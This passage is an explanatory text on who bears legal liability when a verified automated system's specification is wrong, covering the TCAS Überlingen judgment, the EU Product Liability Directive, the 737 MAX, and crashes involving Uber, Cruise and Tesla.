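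Governments do sometimes approve a formula directly. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment exceeds

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed. The rule applies if the other vehicle keeps its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay, followed by braking at 6 m/s².

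A developer can turn this rule into a closed-loop property, and an approval authority can test the car against it. The formula is public, so engineers outside the company can also dispute whether 6 m/s² is the right value, for example for a wet road.

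## Who answers in law when the specification was wrong?

Suppose a carmaker adopts the dry-road rule from the first section, full braking from 56 metres at 30 m/s, and proves that its network obeys it. One wet evening, a car approaches a broken-down van, and the network brakes at 56 metres, as proved. The car needs twice that distance to stop on the wet road, so it hits the van at about 21 m/s and injures its driver. The proof was sound, but the specification was wrong because it assumed a dry road.

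The injured driver could sue several people or organisations, each with a defence of its own.

| Possible defendant | Likely defence | Weakness of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the property | A written requirement is information, not a product, and an employer answers for its staff | A consultant who gave careless advice may still be liable for negligence |
| Supplier of the network | It built what the carmaker ordered | It may have helped to choose the specification, or known that it was wrong |
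| Carmaker | The law required this design, or nobody could have discovered the danger | The carmaker chose the specification, and everyone knows that roads get wet |
| Operator or person at the wheel | They used an approved system as instructed | The instructions may require constant supervision |
| Certifying authority | It had discretion over what to check | It may have missed an obvious fault |
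| Standards body | Its document was voluntary | A whole industry may have relied on it |
| Vendor of the verifier | The tool gave the right answer about the property it received | None here, though a false proof would be another matter |

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that someone was careless. Many countries also have strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product can be defective even if it does exactly what its makers specified. American law separates manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its own design, from design defects, where the design itself is unsafe. A sound proof that a product meets its specification is good evidence against a manufacturing defect but little evidence against a design defect.

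### The judgment on TCAS

The closest precedent concerns the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where the TCAS II units did not reverse their advice in time. Relatives of 30 of the dead sued two American manufacturers, Honeywell and ACSS, in Barcelona. Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, applied New Jersey law to Honeywell and Arizona law to ACSS in *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015).

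A proposal to correct the reversal rules had existed since 2000, and the appeal court had treated the lack of that correction as a design defect. The Supreme Court overturned that finding. An FAA order of December 1998 required particular algorithms, and the FAA did not approve an improved version of the correction until April 2009, so the manufacturers could not lawfully have sold it in 2002. They also argued that no better design had been technically possible. The court rejected this defence because it depends on the state of science and technology, not on what regulators allow.

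The manufacturers still had to pay because the Supreme Court left in place the appeal court's findings of a manufacturing defect and an information defect. The appeal court found that the conditions for a reversal existed and that correctly working units would have issued one. The pilot's guide also failed to make clear that crews must follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. The manufacturers were therefore liable for failing to follow the specification and for explaining it badly, but not for the error in the specification itself.

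They had also argued that TCAS was at worst useless, since controllers and pilots had created the danger. The Tribunal Supremo answered that a safety device is defective if it fails to prevent the harm it exists to prevent, and compared TCAS to an airbag.

*The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) reports that the trial court awarded about $10.5 million and the appeal court $66.5 million. The Supreme Court then halved the amounts ACSS owed, because Arizona divides damages by share of fault and the Swiss air traffic control company was equally to blame. Honeywell got no such reduction under New Jersey law because the Swiss company was not a party to the case.

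Other courts held different parties responsible. In 2006, a German court held Germany responsible because the country had never validly transferred control of the airspace where the planes collided to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company. Three were managers, who received suspended prison sentences.

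### The new European rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive. (The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction moved the start forward by one day, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.)

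A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, which can differ from what the engineers specified. People expect a car to allow for rain, so the van driver would have a strong case. A warning in the manual would not be enough to make an otherwise defective car safe.

The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court presumes a defect in any of these situations, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

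- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity.

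The disclosure rule could bring verification records into court. Property files, counterexamples and notes on why engineers accepted a deviation are potential evidence, and a judge may order the company to present them in a form that others can understand. A formal specification can therefore help the claimant. In the van case, it would show that the designers had assumed 8 m/s² of braking.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew. Since Bak and Tran published their simulated ACAS Xu collisions in 2022, a company that used those networks could hardly argue that nobody could have found the fault. In a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C, an English court went further and held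 that this defence fails once the general risk is known, even if no test can identify the infected bags. By that reasoning, a company could not use the defence merely because nobody had found the particular image its network misread, since researchers have known for years that networks misread images.

Courts in different countries may still decide such cases differently. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

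Another defence applies if the product is defective because it complied with legal requirements. In *Autonomous Systems in Aviation*, Emanuilov (2017) examined the similar defence in the 1985 directive and found it narrow. Most regulations set minimum standards, which leave the manufacturer free to do better, and several countries do not count voluntary standards. TCAS was an exception because the FAA had prescribed the algorithms. Emanuilov doubts that a regulation for a learning system could ever be that precise. If an authority only tests how a system behaves, complying with the authority's rules does not cause the defect, so the defence fails.

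A component supplier is not liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. A company that trained the braking network to the carmaker's dry-road specification could use this defence. The carmaker would owe the van driver the same amount even if a third party had contributed to the damage, because such a contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The result would differ from the one ACSS obtained under Arizona law.

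EU countries must write the directive into national law before it can bind private companies. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

### What the AI laws add

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. An earlier section described a language model that turned "younger than 50" into "at most 50" in a property about credit applicants. Someone who was denied a loan because of that mistake would need another legal basis for a claim.

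The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped in some such cases. It kept the requirement to prove fault, but let courts presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output. It would also have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about reviving the proposal.

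The EU's AI Act regulates companies but does not itself compensate victims. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postpones the deadline for standalone systems to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. A network that acts as a safety component in a power grid would count as standalone. Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws.

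The postponement also affects claims for compensation. A breach of a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect, but a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. Until December 2027, someone injured by a badly specified grid controller would have to rely on another rule or presumption.

### Design defects in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts in some states also consider how safe consumers expect the product to be.

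The van driver could propose, as the alternative design, a corrected property that requires the car to brake from 112 metres on a wet road. The carmaker might reply that the car cannot measure how slippery the road is, and that braking from 112 metres on every road would cause rear-end collisions. The court would then have to make the comparison the designers should have made, between a specification that may be too strict and one that rests on a false assumption.

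Compliance with a safety regulation is evidence that a design is reasonable, but it usually doesn't settle whether the manufacturer is liable. Under US federal law, a manufacturer that meets a vehicle safety standard can still be liable under state law. The main exception is a claim that would conflict with federal policy. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. Compliance with a voluntary standard carries less weight than compliance with a regulation.

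Military suppliers have a stronger defence. In 1988, in a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met: the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A proof could help show that the equipment conformed. The third condition would deny the defence to a contractor that knew the specification was wrong and did not warn the government.

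Claims against the other parties rarely succeed. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that people could not sue the US government over how it had spot-checked airliner designs. Emanuilov finds that cases holding standards bodies liable are just as rare in Europe, although aviation regulators often turn those bodies' documents into binding rules. One American exception came in 1996, when New Jersey's highest court held an association of blood banks liable for negligence. The association had not recommended a test that could have screened out some infected donations, and its members had relied on its standards.

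A vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell federal regulators within five working days and repair the vehicles for free. This recall process doesn't require anyone to establish who wrote the wrong rule, so Waymo could correct its cars' behaviour at school buses within months. A recall doesn't compensate anyone who has already been hurt.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of harm from a wrong assumption in a specification, though the software involved had no learned component.

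The software, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. This version needed a second signal to activate and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the need for the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could then trigger MCAS, which could activate again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it.

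Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a familiar type of fault and respond within about four seconds. On that basis, it classified the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a failed sensor would also cause. Investigators for a US House committee later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

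The FAA accepted the design after delegating much of the review to Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how far MCAS had been extended. The pilot manuals did not describe MCAS.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, more than 20 times, and the crew lost control. All 189 people aboard died. The same software brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about how pilots would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

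| Party | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Boeing, criminal case | In 2021 it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion: a $243.6 million penalty, $500 million for families and $1.77 billion for airlines. A 2025 agreement added a second penalty of the same size and $444.5 million for families, and a judge then dismissed the case |
| Boeing, civil claims | It accepted sole liability for compensating the families of those killed on Flight 302 and settled most claims. In November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded one family over $28 million |
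| Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg | They paid $200 million and $1 million to settle a regulator's claims that they had misled investors |
| Boeing's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner | A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022 |
| FAA | No court held it liable, but Congress ordered it to review its assumptions about pilots |

The criminal case against Boeing was about deceiving the FAA, not about the four-second assumption. If Boeing had told everyone the truth and still been wrong about how quickly pilots would react, it might have faced only the civil claims. Those claims would have been strong, because the later fix was a reasonable alternative design. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilots.

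### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

The official response to the Tempe crash focused on the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company had settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court examined the rules that made the software discard a pedestrian's past positions or delay braking by a second.

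Cruise paid penalties for what it told officials after its car dragged a pedestrian, not for the software that made the car pull over after hitting her. Its first written reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. It agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise also settled with the woman, reportedly for at least $8 million. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the cars were not safe for public use, and the suspension probably cost the company far more than the fines.

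In August 2025, a jury examined the limits of Tesla's Autopilot driving software. A Tesla using Autopilot had run through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, killing a woman and badly injuring her companion. The driver was reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for. In specification terms, the company had stated an operational design domain without enforcing it.

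The jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict, arguing that no car could have prevented the crash while the driver was pressing the accelerator. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, so the risk was already known.

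### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates how the whole vehicle behaves. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. For each authorised vehicle, a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when it issues a valid request. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

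A careful driver slows down in the rain, so a company could not defend the van crash by pointing to a proof that covers only dry roads. But the "careful and competent" requirement has no numbers in it, and engineers still have to turn it into formal properties. It is also unclear how much one bad decision counts against a fleet that is safer than human drivers on average.

Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays injured people before anyone has to establish who is liable, and can then recover the cost from whoever is, such as the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously hurt. This offence targets conduct like Cruise's after the dragging.

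For other products, including drones, Britain relies on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Leloudas and Bulut argue in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Strict Product Liability in the UK* that the Act needs reform because automation makes product defects, rather than human error, the main source of accidents. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out, so the law will differ within the United Kingdom.

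### Who is the author?

Strict liability makes the manufacturer pay whether or not anyone can identify who wrote the specification. Authorship still matters when a claimant has to prove negligence, when the manufacturer tries to recover its costs from someone else, and when a prosecutor considers charges.

The ACAS Xu table has no single author, because its designers and the standards organisations all contributed to it. If a regulator required the exact table and one of its entries caused a collision, the manufacturer could rely on the TCAS judgment in its defence. A network that only approximates the table weakens this defence, because the manufacturer would have to show that the harmful advice came from the table rather than from an error by the network. A safety net that guarantees agreement with the table would therefore have legal as well as technical value.

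No regulator requires the default radius of 8/255, and the researchers who popularised it did not recommend it for vehicles. A company that adopts it for a car has made its own choice. Arguing that everyone uses the same number would not help the company much. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for not carrying working radio receivers, although most other tugs did not carry them either.

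When a specification comes from physics, nobody is legally responsible for the laws of motion, but someone chose the braking and reaction time it assumes. If a regulation supplies those values, as UN Regulation 157 does for when another car cuts in, the manufacturer can point to it. But that is only a partial answer, because the regulation sets a minimum and the manufacturer could have designed the car to do better.

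When a property is mined, a program or language model produces the text, and there may be no person who decided it was right. The developers of the older system that supplied the data never agreed to its use as a safety standard. The tool's vendor can argue that the customer should have checked the result. Many research tools are also free and open-source, and the EU directive excludes such software when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

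Even a commercial vendor might argue that the property is information and therefore not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A court might treat a wrong number in a property file the same way, or it might regard the mining program itself as the defective product. No known judgment has decided this question.

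When a named expert signs a requirement, investigators have someone to question and the manufacturer has someone to seek compensation from. If the expert is an employee, the employer normally pays. An independent consultant could face a negligence claim, but only for falling below the standard of a competent specialist, so an honest mistake may not be enough. The signature also shows that somebody considered the requirement, which can help the manufacturer if carelessness is the issue.

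### Should the system maker always be responsible?

The strongest reason to hold the system maker responsible is that it decides what to build and when to sell it. It can test the specification, refuse a dubious one, buy insurance and include the cost in the price. An injured pedestrian can do none of these. If victims had to find the specification's author first, a company could avoid paying by using a mined property that has no author. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member of the European Parliament, quoted by Stanciuc, in a comparison of AI to ordinary goods.

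The rule would also counter the tendency to blame the nearest person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Vasquez is an obvious example, because she was watching her phone but did not write the rule that delayed the brakes.

But the maker sometimes cannot correct the specification. The TCAS units on two aircraft have to coordinate, so one manufacturer could not have changed the reversal rules alone even if the FAA had allowed it. Making the manufacturer pay for those rules would have put no pressure on the authority that could change them. Emanuilov also warns that uncertain liability may discourage companies from developing autonomous aircraft systems, or from sharing information about small risks for fear of claims.

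Companies may also write vaguer specifications, because a precise property gives a claimant's lawyer more to attack than "the car shall brake appropriately" does. The disclosure rules only partly solve this. They let a court penalise a company for hiding a document, but they do not require the company to write a precise property. Safety regulators would have to require that.

Operators can also cause harm that a maker could not reasonably prevent, for example by switching off a safety function. Under EU rules, a third party's conduct does not reduce the maker's liability, which seems harsh in such cases. But the maker can sometimes recover part of the cost from the operator under national law, and can usually bear the delay and expense of a second lawsuit better than the victim can.

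These objections are better reasons to share the final cost than to make the victim wait. The system maker should normally pay first, then recover money from any supplier, consultant or operator who was at fault. Criminal responsibility should depend on what each person knew and did.

When the law prescribes a design in detail, the victim may still receive nothing if the maker has a complete defence and the public authority is almost impossible to sue. The EU directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover damages from anyone. A government that dictates an exact specification has taken over the maker's decision, so it should fund compensation when the specification proves wrong.
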